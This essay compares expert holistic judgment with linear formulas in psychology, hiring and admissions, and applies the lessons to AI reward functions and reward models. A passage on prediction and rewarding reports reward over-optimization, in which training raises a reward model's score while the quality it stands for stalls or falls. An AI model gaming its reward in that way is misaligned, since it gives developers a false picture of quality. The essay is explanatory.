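# Why simple linear reward models can beat expert judgment, and what that means for oversight

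## What is being compared: expert judgment, weighted sums and reward functions

Applied psychologists have long asked whether an expert's overall judgment or a fixed formula better predicts an outcome from the same facts about a person. Paul Meehl's 1954 book made this question of clinical versus statistical prediction famous, and *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), an article on Meehl's work, lists drawing attention to it among his main contributions. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish the two methods by how they combine the facts. In a holistic judgment, which the older literature calls clinical, a person reaches a conclusion by thinking the case over informally, perhaps with colleagues. In mechanical combination, an explicit procedure such as an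 equation turns the facts into an answer, and the same facts always give the same answer. Developers of AI systems now face a version of this choice. They train systems to earn a high score, which can come from a formula, a model fitted to human choices, or a person's reading of each case.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes two hypothetical applicants to a graduate program. One has a score of 750 on the GRE, the standard admission test for American graduate schools, and an undergraduate grade point average (GPA) of 3.3 out of 4. The other has a GRE score of 680 and a GPA of 3.7. Committee members who read both files can reasonably disagree, since one may think the first applicant is sharper and another may think the second has shown more persistence.

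To compute the weighted sum, we first convert each score to its position within the range that Dawes gives for serious applicants, which is 500 to 800 for the GRE and 3.0 to 4.0 for the GPA. The first applicant gets 0.83 and 0.30, and the second gets 0.60 and 0.70. With equal weights the totals are 1.13 and 1.30, so the second applicant gets the place. The first would win only if the GRE counted for more than about 1.7 times as much as the GPA. Whether it should is debatable, but the committee can debate it directly because the weights are explicit.

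### Four jobs in one evaluation

Evaluating a case involves four tasks: choosing the cues (the pieces of information to look at), scoring the case on each cue, deciding how much each cue counts, and combining the scores into a verdict. An expert who judges holistically does all four at once and may not notice that they are separate.

Dawes describes a case in which different people chose the cues, scored them and weighted them. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullet with a hollow-point one, and the American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued over particular bullets. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should and should not do. Their answers gave three cues: stopping an attacker, causing serious injury, and endangering bystanders. Ballistics experts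 then scored each bullet on each cue. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman proposed equal ones and added up the scores. The bullet they found stopped attackers better than the one in use and was less likely to injure or to threaten bystanders, and the city council accepted it. The weights may have mattered less than the story suggests, because choosing and scoring the cues had already narrowed the options. Dawes notes that all but eight of the bullets were beaten outright by some other bullet, so any weighting would have picked one of those eight.

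The dispute over experts and formulas is mostly about the last two jobs. Dawes holds that people are good at picking cues and at coding them so that higher means better, but bad at integrating them, especially when the cues come in units as different as test points and grades. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, had argued more harshly that, for the best predictions, the human judge should decide which variables go in and do nothing else. But the studies behind this view give both sides the same codable facts. A clinician's dislike of a patient, even if it happens to be informative, does not enter the comparison. The studies therefore test how well people combine facts, and provide much less evidence about what a good observer gains by noticing something that no form covers.

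### Weights, units and validity

A linear model is a weighted sum of cues. In a proper linear model, the weights are fitted to past cases, usually by ordinary regression, so that the sum predicts the criterion variable (the outcome of interest, such as later success in a program) as well as possible. In an improper linear model, the weights are chosen some other way. They may be equal, random apart from their sign, set by intuition, or copied from how a judge weighs the cues.

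Whoever picks the weights must first put the cues on a common scale. Adding the raw numbers in the admissions example puts the first applicant ahead by 753.3 to 683.7, because the whole range of the GPA counts for only one GRE point. If the college had reported grades out of 1,000, the same applicants would have grades of 825 and 925, and the second would win by 1,605 to 1,575. Dawes calls equal weighting of such raw scores nonsensical. Standardizing solves the problem by subtracting the group's average from each score and dividing by the group's standard deviation, so that every cue measures how far a case is above or below the average, in standard deviations. Positions within a range, as used above, are a rough substitute. Unit weights are equal weights on standardized cues that all point in the right direction.

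Researchers usually judge predictions by their validity, the correlation between the predictions and what happened, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Correlation suits choices among candidates because it depends heavily on getting the order right. It comes out too high when a model is tested on the same cases used to estimate its weights, because the weights fit chance patterns in the sample as well as real ones. Researchers use cross-validation to avoid this, estimating the weights on one group of cases and testing them on another.

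Dawes's data from the University of Oregon show how large the correction can be. The cues were GRE score, GPA and the selectivity of the student's college, and the criterion was the faculty's later rating of 111 graduate students. Weights fitted and tested on the same students had a validity of .54, which fell to .38 under cross-validation. A sum with equal weights had a validity of .48. The admissions committee's ratings had a validity of .19, though Dawes could use only 23 of the students for that comparison.

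Better predictions do not always lead to much better decisions. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) studied more than 13,000 applications to a large master's program in public policy and found that adding GRE scores to GPA substantially improved predictions of first-year grades. When they used those predictions to inform admissions, the scores helped only modestly.

### From predictions to rewards

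Sometimes nobody can measure the criterion variable. Dawes remarks that a graduate school might like to select for a fulfilled professional life but would have to wait at least 20 years to record one, so it has nothing to fit weights to. People who train AI systems are often in that position, because they have no record of how good a chatbot's answer really was.

What they have is a reward function. In reinforcement learning a system makes attempts, receives a number for each, and changes so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more frequent. The reward function is the rule that produces the number. In its linear form it is the same weighted sum as before:

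R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Each f is a feature of the behavior (the older term is "cue"), and each w is the weight on that feature. For a delivery robot, f₁ might be the number of parcels delivered, f₂ the minutes taken and f₃ the number of collisions, with negative weights on the last two.

In a hand-designed reward, a person chooses both the features and the weights. In the extreme case, the only feature is whether a model's code passes a set of tests. A program runs the tests and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that such checks work only where a machine can verify the output, and that even there they usually capture a narrow notion of quality.

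A rubric reward breaks quality into written criteria. A grader, often another language model, marks the output on each criterion separately, and a program adds up the marks. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a project on teaching language models to behave appropriately in different cultures, used a similar reward for comparison. A language model marked each answer for cultural fit, social fit and politeness, and the reward combined the three marks using weights that changed over time.

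For a learned reward, people compare pairs of outputs and say which they prefer. A reward model then learns a scoring rule from their choices, without anyone writing down its terms.

| Job | Holistic judgment | Hand-designed reward | Rubric reward | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the cues | The judge, often without listing them | The designer | The author of the rubric | Training |
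| Scoring each cue | The judge | A program or sensor | A grader, one criterion at a time | The network's inner layers |
| Setting the weights | The judge, afresh for each case | The designer | The author of the rubric | Training |
| Combining | The judge | Addition | Addition | Addition, in the last layer |

### How comparisons train a reward model

The standard method rests on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give every answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The model then assumes that

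P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point means people choose A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each pair carries a penalty of −ln σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. The penalty is 0.13 when the model has a pair right by two points and 2.13 when it has a pair wrong by two points, so the mistaken pairs have the most influence on training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only the differences matter, adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 4.2 has no meaning on its own.

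The formula is also a hypothesis about what people prefer. For tasks with many steps, the common version assumes that people prefer whichever stretch of behavior has collected more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, think this is wrong. In one of their examples, one car is speeding toward a brick wall but has not hit it yet, while another escapes the wall with a scrape. The first car has lost no reward so far, but they expect most people to prefer the second. They propose that people judge how far each stretch departs from the best decisions available, and this version predicted real human choices better in their experiment with a simple grid world.

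The last step of a modern reward model is a weighted sum. Developers take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes. Yuan and colleagues write this number as r = w·h + b, where h is the list of numbers the network holds at the end of the answer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. In Liu and colleagues' table, h has 4,096 entries for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model and 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

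This would be a proper linear model with several thousand cues if h stayed fixed, but developers usually train the whole network on the comparisons, so training changes the cues as well as the weights. A reward model is therefore linear only in features it has learned, and Dawes's findings do not carry over just because the last step is addition. People had chosen Dawes's cues, could name them, and knew whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Nobody knows that in advance for the entries of h, so giving them equal weights would make no sense.

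An outsider can still approximate a reward model with a readable weighted sum of features. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label about 160,800 pairs of dialogues for 19 named features, then regressed a reward model's scores on the labels. Harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text with the other features held equal, on a scale from −8.5 to 6.2. In 26% of the pairs, the reward model gave the higher score to the text that people had rejected.

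That last figure is a form of accuracy, the usual test of a reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, with ties counting half, and measures it on pairs the model did not see in training. Accuracy on these unseen pairs is the counterpart of cross-validated validity.

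### Predicting and rewarding

An admissions formula ranks people who already exist. Applicants may study harder for the test once they learn the formula, but adding up this year's scores does not change this year's applicants. A reward function also affects which cases there are to score, because training makes the system produce more of whatever scores well. Liu and colleagues describe this in statistical terms. A reward model learns from one population of answers, but training moves the system toward another, so accuracy on the first does not guarantee accuracy on the second. The errors also do not cancel out, because training multiplies the answers that the model scores too highly. This can lead to over-optimization, where the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls.

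Yuan and colleagues tested Skywork, a general-purpose reward model, as both a selector and a training reward on a benchmark of culturally appropriate behavior. When Skywork picked the best of 16 finished answers, its picks scored slightly worse than random ones (55.4 against 56.9, averaged over several language models). When it supplied the reward for training a small model, Qwen3-4B, that model's score fell from 56.2 to 24.0. Malformed output does not explain the fall, since the scores of valid answers alone dropped just as far. But on the team's own benchmark, the same training raised the model's score slightly, from 3.27 to 3.52 out of 5, and a reward model that the team had trained on cultural comparisons did not lower scores on either test. The large drop was therefore specific to a reward model working outside its specialty. Still, that model's errors lowered scores by about a point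 and a half when it chose among existing answers, and by 32 points when it was used for training.

Accuracy tests can miss this. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models by how much they improved the language models trained with them. Reward models that scored higher on RewardBench2, a public test of how well reward models rank answers, tended to produce less improvement. Accuracy on examples from the training set predicted improvement better.

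There are three positions on who should do the four jobs when the stakes are high. The first is to trust a formula in which people choose and score the cues and fixed weights, even crude ones, combine the scores. The second is to learn the reward from people's comparisons, since people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write the ideal answer or say what makes it good. The third is to keep the expert and the written rule, because someone has to notice and take responsibility for cases that neither the weights nor the training data cover.

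## The case for the formula: what the comparisons found

People who favor the formula claim only that, given the same recorded cues as an expert, it predicts the outcome at least as well, usually better, and in far less time. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave the Apgar score as an example. A doctor or nurse scores a newborn 0, 1 or 2 on heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and color, and the total replaces a general impression of how the baby is doing.

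### From 20 studies to 136

When clinical psychology became a profession after World War II, researchers expected equations to show how well a patient's file alone could predict something like response to treatment, and they expected experienced clinicians to do better. Dawes wrote in 1972 that the equations had instead turned out to be an upper limit on how well clinicians predicted. Meehl's 1954 book reviewed about 20 studies that compared the two methods. In every study, the equation predicted at least as well as the clinicians, even though many of the equations were far from the best possible.

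The formula sometimes won by very little. In 1943 Ted Sarbin compared two ways of predicting college grades. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) recounts that a regression on high-school rank and an entrance test did better than clinical psychologists who had the same data and much more. A later meta-analysis, *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013), gives the correlations between predicted and actual grades. In one group of 89 students, they were .70 for the formula and .69 for the psychologists, which is practically a tie. In a second group, of 73 students, they were .45 and .35.

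Grove and Meehl later searched for every study in which people and a formula had made predictions about the same cases. They excluded any in which the formula had more information than the people, but kept the many in which the people had more. *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, a chapter from a book on epistemology, reports that they found 136 studies with 617 comparisons, on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole violations and bankruptcies. The formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the two methods were about equal in another 64, and the people were clearly better in eight.

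Grove and Meehl found nothing in common among the eight exceptions and attributed them to chance and to the clinicians' extra information. In a 1996 preface to his book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl put the share of the same 136 studies favoring clinicians at no more than 5 percent, though eight out of 136 is closer to 6. More importantly, the two methods were about equally accurate in the other 64 studies, nearly half of the total, so the case for using the formula there rests on its lower cost.

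Counting wins also doesn't show how large they were. A 2006 meta-analysis of predictions by mental health practitioners covered 67 studies from 56 years of research. In its most stringent set of comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than the practitioners. The advantage varied with what was being predicted, the source of the data, the type of formula and how much information each side had. Formulas and clinicians are closer to even in medical diagnosis, and *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences there mainly to how readily each method classifies a case as positive.

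### Dawes's five tasks

Meehl's studies compared experts with formulas whose weights were fitted to past outcomes. In 1979, Dawes used five tasks to test how badly one could choose the weights and still do better than the experts.

In the first, 29 clinical psychologists used 11 personality-test scores to judge whether each of 861 psychiatric patients would later be diagnosed with neurosis or psychosis. In the second and third, the judges predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois from 10 cues, including test scores, college grades and ratings by other students. The judges were 80 other graduate students at Illinois in one case and 41 at Oregon in the other. The fourth was the Oregon admissions case, with faculty ratings as the outcome to be predicted. The fifth was a laboratory exercise in which people estimated the value of ellipses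 from their size, shape and grayness and learned the true value after each guess. The experimenters calculated that value by multiplying the three cues in pairs and adding the products.

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, cross-validated | Regression, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
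| Grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Faculty ratings | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
| Value of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – | .97 |

The first three columns are averages. A model of the judge is a linear model fitted to one judge's verdicts and then used in the judge's place. It is fitted without any data on the real outcomes, yet on average it predicted them better than the judge in all five tasks. Judge by judge, the model did better than its own judge for all 80 of the Illinois students, 40 of the 41 at Oregon and 26 of the 29 clinical psychologists.

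Dawes first explained this by saying that judges have sound principles but apply them unevenly when they are tired, bored or swayed by the strength of the last file, while the model keeps only the principles. In his 1972 paper, he wrote that this explanation was wrong. He had thought it too absurd to check whether the judge's weights mattered at all, but when he had no better work for a research assistant who could program, he asked the assistant to find out.

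The assistant oriented every cue so that higher values predicted a higher outcome. For each cue he then drew a number from a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, dropped any minus sign and used the result as the weight. About half of these weights fall below 0.67 and about a third exceed 1, so one cue can easily count several times as much as another. The program applied the weights to the standardized cues, computed the validity of the sum, and repeated the process 10,000 times for each task. Drawing the weights evenly from a fixed range instead gave essentially the same results.

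On average, the random sums predicted better than the judges in four tasks and equally well in the fifth. They also predicted better than the models of the judges in three tasks, though slightly worse on the psychiatric patients and clearly worse on the ellipses. Random weights matched cross-validated regression only on the faculty ratings, and on the psychiatric patients they had a validity of .30, compared with .46 for regression. The table therefore does not support the claim in *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules* that random models are as reliable as proper ones.

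Equal weights did better than the average randomly weighted sum every time, as a short proof in Dawes's paper shows they must. They also did better than cross-validated regression at predicting grades and faculty ratings. Crude weights work so well mostly for statistical reasons, which depend on people having chosen good cues and given each one the correct sign.

The admissions row is the closest in the table to a real decision by real decision makers, but it is also the least certain. The committee's .19 comes from only 23 of the 111 students, because the admissions rating scale had changed slightly from year to year. A 95% confidence interval for a correlation of .19 in 23 cases runs from about −.24 to .56, which includes every other figure in that row. The sample also contains only students the committee had admitted, so nobody could see how the applicants it rated lowest would have done.

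The two grade tasks use the same 90 students and the same cues, so their last three columns are identical. The table therefore has four sets of cases, one of them artificial. The judges in both grade tasks were graduate students with no particular experience in admissions.

On the psychiatric patients, equal weights had a validity of .34 and regression .46, both higher than the clinicians' .28. Squaring the correlations shows that equal weights accounted for about 12% of the variation in outcomes and regression for about 21%. With 861 patients and 11 scores, regression had about 78 cases for each cue, compared with nine in the grade data. With that many past cases, fitting the weights can be well worth the effort.

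### Hiring and admissions

Kuncel and colleagues studied employers' and universities' decisions about applicants. They searched the literature up to 2008 and found 17 studies, with 25 separate samples, that had combined the same information both by formula and by expert judgment. With one partial exception, the formula used no information that the experts lacked.

Some studies had fitted the formula's weights and tested them on the same people, so Kuncel and colleagues lowered those studies' correlations in two ways. The milder correction estimates how well the formula would predict if its weights came from the whole population. The stricter one estimates how well weights fitted to one sample would predict in a new sample.

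| Outcome | Samples | Formula, milder correction | Formula, stricter correction | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .44 | .40 | .28 |
| Advancement | 5 | .42 | .36 | .36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | .31 | .31 | .16 |
| Grades | 6 | .58 | .56 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | .47 | .46 | .46 |

The evidence is firmest for job performance, where there are nine samples and the formula predicts clearly better under either correction. Kuncel and colleagues describe the gap as an improvement in prediction of more than 50% using the milder correction. The stricter one gives 43%. They estimate that an employer who hires 30% of applicants loses about a quarter of the benefit of its selection system by letting experts combine the information. For advancement and for academic outcomes other than grades, the formula no longer predicts better than the experts under the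 stricter correction. The training result is based on only 188 people.

Before any correction, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception is Robertson and Hall's 1964 study of success in graduate school, where faculty ratings had a validity of .74 and the formula had .54. The study had only 38 students, and the faculty had one measure of achievement that the formula did not use. Dawes wrote in 1979 that a search of the literature had turned up no study in which experts did better than a formula with the same codable cues. This study does not contradict him, because the faculty had the extra measure, but it is an example of experts doing much better when they had slightly more information.

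### Random weights in three hiring datasets

Dawes and his colleagues had reported only the average validity of their randomly weighted sums, so it was unclear how often an unlucky set of weights would do worse than the experts. *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) answered this question with records from a consulting firm that assessed candidates for management jobs. The firm's psychologists all had doctorates and training in this kind of assessment. They watched candidates in group discussions and work simulations, interviewed them and gave them tests. They then rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as communication, leadership and motivation, and gave an overall rating of fit with the job. The outcome to be predicted was a supervisor's later rating of the person's job performance.

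Yu and Kuncel compared the overall rating with several ways of adding up the seven separate ratings. In one simulation they drew seven random positive weights and applied them to every candidate. In another they drew new weights for each candidate. They ran each simulation 10,000 times.

| | Financial services firm | Food retailer, 1980–1988 | Food retailer, 1989–1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 231 | 195 | 421 |
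| Validity of psychologists' overall ratings | .17 | .16 | .13 |
| Equal weights | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Same random weights for all candidates, average | .18 | .34 | .24 |
| New random weights for each candidate, average | .09 | .16 | .12 |
| Regression, same cases | .25 | .40 | .30 |
| Runs in which the same random weights for all did better than the psychologists | 77% | 100% | 100% |

At the food retailer, every one of the 10,000 sets of random weights predicted performance better than the psychologists did, in both periods. The formula added up the seven ratings that the psychologists themselves had made. They had noticed things about the candidates that predicted performance, but lost much of that information when they formed an overall view. Their predictions were worse even though they may also have known more about each candidate than the seven ratings contain, including test profiles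 and résumés.

The financial firm's 77% is weaker evidence than it sounds. All the runs use the same 231 people, so the percentage shows how much the choice of weights matters, but not how another group of candidates would have turned out. The average random sum was only .01 ahead of the psychologists, which is effectively a tie because a correlation from 231 people has a standard error of about .06.

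Some of the retailer figures are also hard to reconcile. In both periods, random weights had a higher average validity than equal weights but beat them in only about a third of the runs. The discrepancy is a few hundredths at most, too little to close the gap with the psychologists.

Redrawing the weights for each candidate cut the average validity roughly in half at both companies. Yu and Kuncel take this as evidence that using the cues consistently matters more than using them in the best way. The psychologists did better than these changing weights in most runs, so their overall ratings were far from arbitrary.

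### Better judges, more information, later outcomes

A university vice-president told Dawes that his research proved only that he had used poor judges. Averages could hide a few outstanding judges, so Dawes looked at each one individually. Of the 29 clinical psychologists, five did better than equal weights and none did better than regression. None of the 80 Illinois students did better than equal weights, and neither did any of the Oregon judges.

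He also cited a study in which 43 bank loan officers tried to identify which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers had chosen the five financial ratios they wanted to see, and on average they classified 74% of the firms correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly. Nine officers did better and three did equally well. Dawes chose this ratio after seeing the results, so the fairer benchmark may be the 78% that linear models had reached under cross-validation on the same task.

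A few judges therefore beat a crude formula. But an employer would have to know in advance who they were, and the best of 29 people on one set of cases will owe part of their lead to luck. Dawes's main reply was that critics kept appealing to better experts but had not produced any in 25 years. The later hiring studies strengthen his reply, because their assessors were professionals who knew the jobs and the organizations. However, Yu and Kuncel had too few candidates per psychologist to calculate each psychologist's validity, so their data cannot show whether the best assessors beat the formula.

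Another objection is that experts would do better if they could use everything they notice, including unrecorded impressions. *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules* argues that a formula can often use impressions too. One formula for predicting how long psychiatric patients would stay in the hospital included the clinician's own rating of each patient's insight into the illness, and it predicted better than the clinician. The chapter also cites several studies in which admissions officers and other gatekeepers judged candidates less accurately after an unstructured interview than from the file alone. These studies are good evidence against ordinary interviews, but they don't address the strongest reason for letting an expert override a score, which is that a rare fact should sometimes settle a case by itself.

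Critics also pointed out that grades and diagnoses are short-term outcomes, while a university wants to know who will have a distinguished career. Dawes agreed that the results could be different for long-term outcomes but saw no reason to expect it. The distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and experts are already less accurate than formulas in the short term. Experts would be more accurate in the long term only if formulas lost accuracy over time much faster than they did, and nobody had explained why that would happen.

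This is a reasonable argument, but it is not data. The closest measure of a long-range outcome in Kuncel and colleagues' hiring studies is advancement, where experts tie with the formula under the stricter correction. But some of those samples used ratings of a person's potential for promotion, so they provide little evidence about careers. Dawes had one example with a much more objective outcome, survival time. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and rated the overall severity of the disease. All of the patients later died. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, while a regression on the features that the same doctors had coded did predict survival. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because they had not been asked to predict survival, only to rate severity.

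Even the formulas' correlations with outcomes are low. A dean told Dawes that if the formula's correlation with later faculty ratings was .4 and the committee's was .2, then "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that the formula accounted for 16% of the variation and the committee for 4%, and that the dean was assuming somebody could predict the other 84%. Much of a career depends on things that aren't in an applicant's file, such as a research group falling apart or a good marriage. A low correlation may be close to the best that anyone can do, and an expert's confidence doesn't show that better prediction is possible.

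Dawes thought this made the choice an ethical one. He once overheard a young woman complain that a psychology department had rejected her on mere numbers, without an interview to find out what she was like. He answered that an interview could not have told them either. A grade average records about three and a half years of work under many professors, and he thought it conceited to suppose that half an hour of conversation, or ten minutes reading a folder, would be fairer. Kuncel and colleagues draw the more practical conclusion that organizations should have their experts gather information about candidates and let a formula combine it.

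## Why crude weights are often good enough

There are three reasons a formula can predict better than the experts who supply its cues. It gives identical cases identical answers, which people do not always do. Most reasonable sets of weights rank cases in nearly the same order, so using crude weights loses little accuracy. And weights fitted to a small number of past cases partly reflect noise, so careful fitting can make predictions worse.

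### Consistency and the lens model

In 1952 the psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgment to looking through a lens. A judge cannot see the outcome and has to infer it from cues, and the outcome has its own relation to the same cues. The judge is accurate to the extent that the two relations match. Tucker put this into an equation in 1964:

accuracy = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

To calculate the terms, a researcher fits two regressions to the same cases using the same cues, one predicting the outcome and the other the judge's verdicts.

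- Accuracy is the validity of the judge's verdicts.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted sum of the cues. The e stands for environment.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the weighted sum that best imitates them. The s stands for subject.
- G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is high when the judge weights the cues much as the outcome does.
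- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge departs from the usual weighting in the same cases, and in the same direction, as the outcome does.

A model of the judge keeps the judge's weights and drops the judge's departures from them. Its Rₛ is therefore 1, the second term of the equation is zero, and its validity is G·Rₑ.

Suppose G is .9, Rₑ is .7, Rₛ is .8 and C is 0. The judge's validity is .9 × .7 × .8, or about .50, and the model's is .9 × .7, or .63. The judge has all the knowledge captured in the model but applies the weights unevenly, which lowers validity by a fifth. To match the model, the judge would have to gain .126 from the second half of the equation. The square root there is about .43, so C would have to be at least about .29, which means the judge's departures from the usual weighting would have to contain a good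 deal of insight.

A judge who consistently applies a complicated rule can still have a low Rₛ, because a weighted sum may imitate the rule badly. But Goldberg argued in *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), drawing on ten years of research, that a linear model usually predicts a judge's verdicts about as well as the judge's own repeated verdicts do. Where that is true, most of the model's errors come from the judge's inconsistency rather than from a complicated rule.

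*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collects these statistics from 78 papers covering 259 settings and almost 320,000 judgments. The published version (2008) covers 249 settings. Across the 259 settings, the judges' validity averaged .55 and their models' validity averaged .64. The last column below applies the equation to the averages, so it only roughly estimates the C that judges would need to equal their models.

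| Judges | G | Rₑ | Rₛ | C found | C needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All settings | .81 | .79 | .80 | .05 | .35 |
| Experts | .68 | .74 | .83 | .17 | .23 |
| Novices | .83 | .81 | .79 | .03 | .39 |

The overall average for C is probably a little low, because Karelaia and Hogarth counted it as 0 in the many experiments that did not report it. They thought this reasonable given how the experimenters had generated the data. The experts' C is fairly close to what a tie would require. C was higher when judges had to find or estimate the cues themselves (.13) than when the experimenter supplied the values (.03). Karelaia and Hogarth suspect that the judges who found or estimated their own cues used information the researchers had left out of their regressions. If so, part of the experts' C comes from extra cues rather than from a subtler way of combining the recorded ones.

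The models had higher average validity than the judges in every subgroup that Karelaia and Hogarth examined. Their lead was smaller when judges were experienced or had a chance to learn the task, and larger when judges were inconsistent and the outcome was easy to predict. But the models' validity was estimated on the same cases used to fit them, which somewhat overstates it. Most of the settings were laboratory exercises, often with only two or three cues.

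Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, looked only at tasks resembling real decisions and left out studies that gave judges feedback. The models did better than the judges in 42 of 52 tasks. Unlike the earlier analysis, this one found no clear evidence that the judges' expertise mattered. In some of the exceptions, the judges did much better. Clinicians estimating IQ from summaries of Rorschach inkblot tests had validities .14 and .17 higher than their models, and five students doing the same task had an advantage of .19. Since even beginners had this advantage, the inkblot scores probably indicate IQ in some way that a straight sum misses. Managers predicting which life insurance salesmen would succeed also did better than their models, by .08.

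### Clinicians, loan officers and their models

Goldberg tested the idea on the 861 psychiatric patients and 29 clinical psychologists in Dawes's first task. Meehl had chosen this task because clinicians believed that the pattern across the 11 test scores mattered more than any sum of them. If experts were good at reading patterns, C should have been high here.

For the typical clinician, G was .68, Rₑ was .46, Rₛ was .77 and C was .08. The clinicians saw something that their linear models missed, but their average validity was .28, and they would have needed a C of about .13 to match the models' average of .31. Dawes's count of 26 winning models is one too high, since Goldberg's table gives 86% of 29, which is 25. In three of the other four cases, the clinician and the model tied to two decimal places, and in the fourth the clinician was ahead by .01.

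A gain of .03 is small, and it varied across the seven hospitals and clinics the patients came from. At one, with 181 patients, the clinicians' C was .19 and they did better than their models by .07. At the smallest, with 42 patients, C was −.16 and the models did better by .10. Data from only one site could have shown either the clinicians or the models doing better.

Goldberg also improved on the typical clinician without a model, by averaging the verdicts of all 29. The average had a validity of .35, and a model of it had only .33. Averaging cancels much of the random variation but keeps whatever insight the clinicians share, so Rₛ rose from .77 to .89 and C from .08 to .13. With so little inconsistency left, a C of about .09 would have been enough for the average to tie with its model. But averaging requires 29 psychologists to read every profile, while equal weights reached .34 on the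 same patients without using their judgments.

For a time, Libby's 1976 study of bank loan officers who predicted bankruptcies was the only published exception to the rule that models outperform the judges they copy. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their models 72%, a statistically significant difference. 77% of the officers did better than their own models. Libby suggested that the officers were unusually skilled and that bankruptcy is an unusually clear-cut outcome.

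Goldberg found a different explanation. Many of the five financial ratios were highly skewed, with most firms close together and a few far away. In a linear model, an increase in a ratio from 2 to 20 counts eighteen times as much as an increase from 1 to 2, but a sensible loan officer would not weigh them that way. After Goldberg rescaled the ratios to remove the skew, 72% of the models did better than their officers. Kaufmann and Wittmann list the models' advantage in the reanalysis as .03.

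The rescaling came after Libby had published, so the result is less convincing than a prediction made in advance. It does show that the officers had an advantage because they knew how to read the scale, unlike a modeler who used the raw numbers. Their way of combining the ratios added nothing once the scale was right.

### The flat maximum

Consistency explains why a model of a judge does better than the judge, but it doesn't explain why random positive weights did about as well as the judges' own weights in Dawes's comparisons.

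In the lens equation, any fixed weighted sum has an Rₛ of 1 and no departures, so its validity is G·Rₑ, where G is its correlation with the best possible sum. If G is .95, the crude sum has 95% of the best sum's validity. When the weights are wrong but positive, G usually isn't very low.

Take two standardized cues, X and Y, whose correlation is r. One admissions committee counts Y double and ranks applicants by X + 2Y. Another counts X double and uses 2X + Y. The covariance of the two totals is 4 + 5r, and each total has a variance of 5 + 4r, so their correlation is

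(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r).

The two committees' totals correlate .80 when the cues are unrelated and .93 when r, the correlation between the cues, is .5. The committees therefore largely agree about the applicants, even though they disagree by a factor of four about the relative importance of the cues. A third committee that weighted the cues equally would agree more closely with both, and its totals would correlate .95 with either committee's when r is 0 and .98 when r is .5.

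A model's validity falls only slightly as its weights move some distance from their best values, which decision researchers call the flat maximum. *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) illustrates the reason with an argument from Bert Green. Suppose one standardized cue has a true weight of .9 and so explains 81% of the variation in the outcome. Using .8 or 1.0 instead still explains 80%. The loss is the square of the error in the weight, so doubling the error to .2 raises the loss from one percentage point to four.

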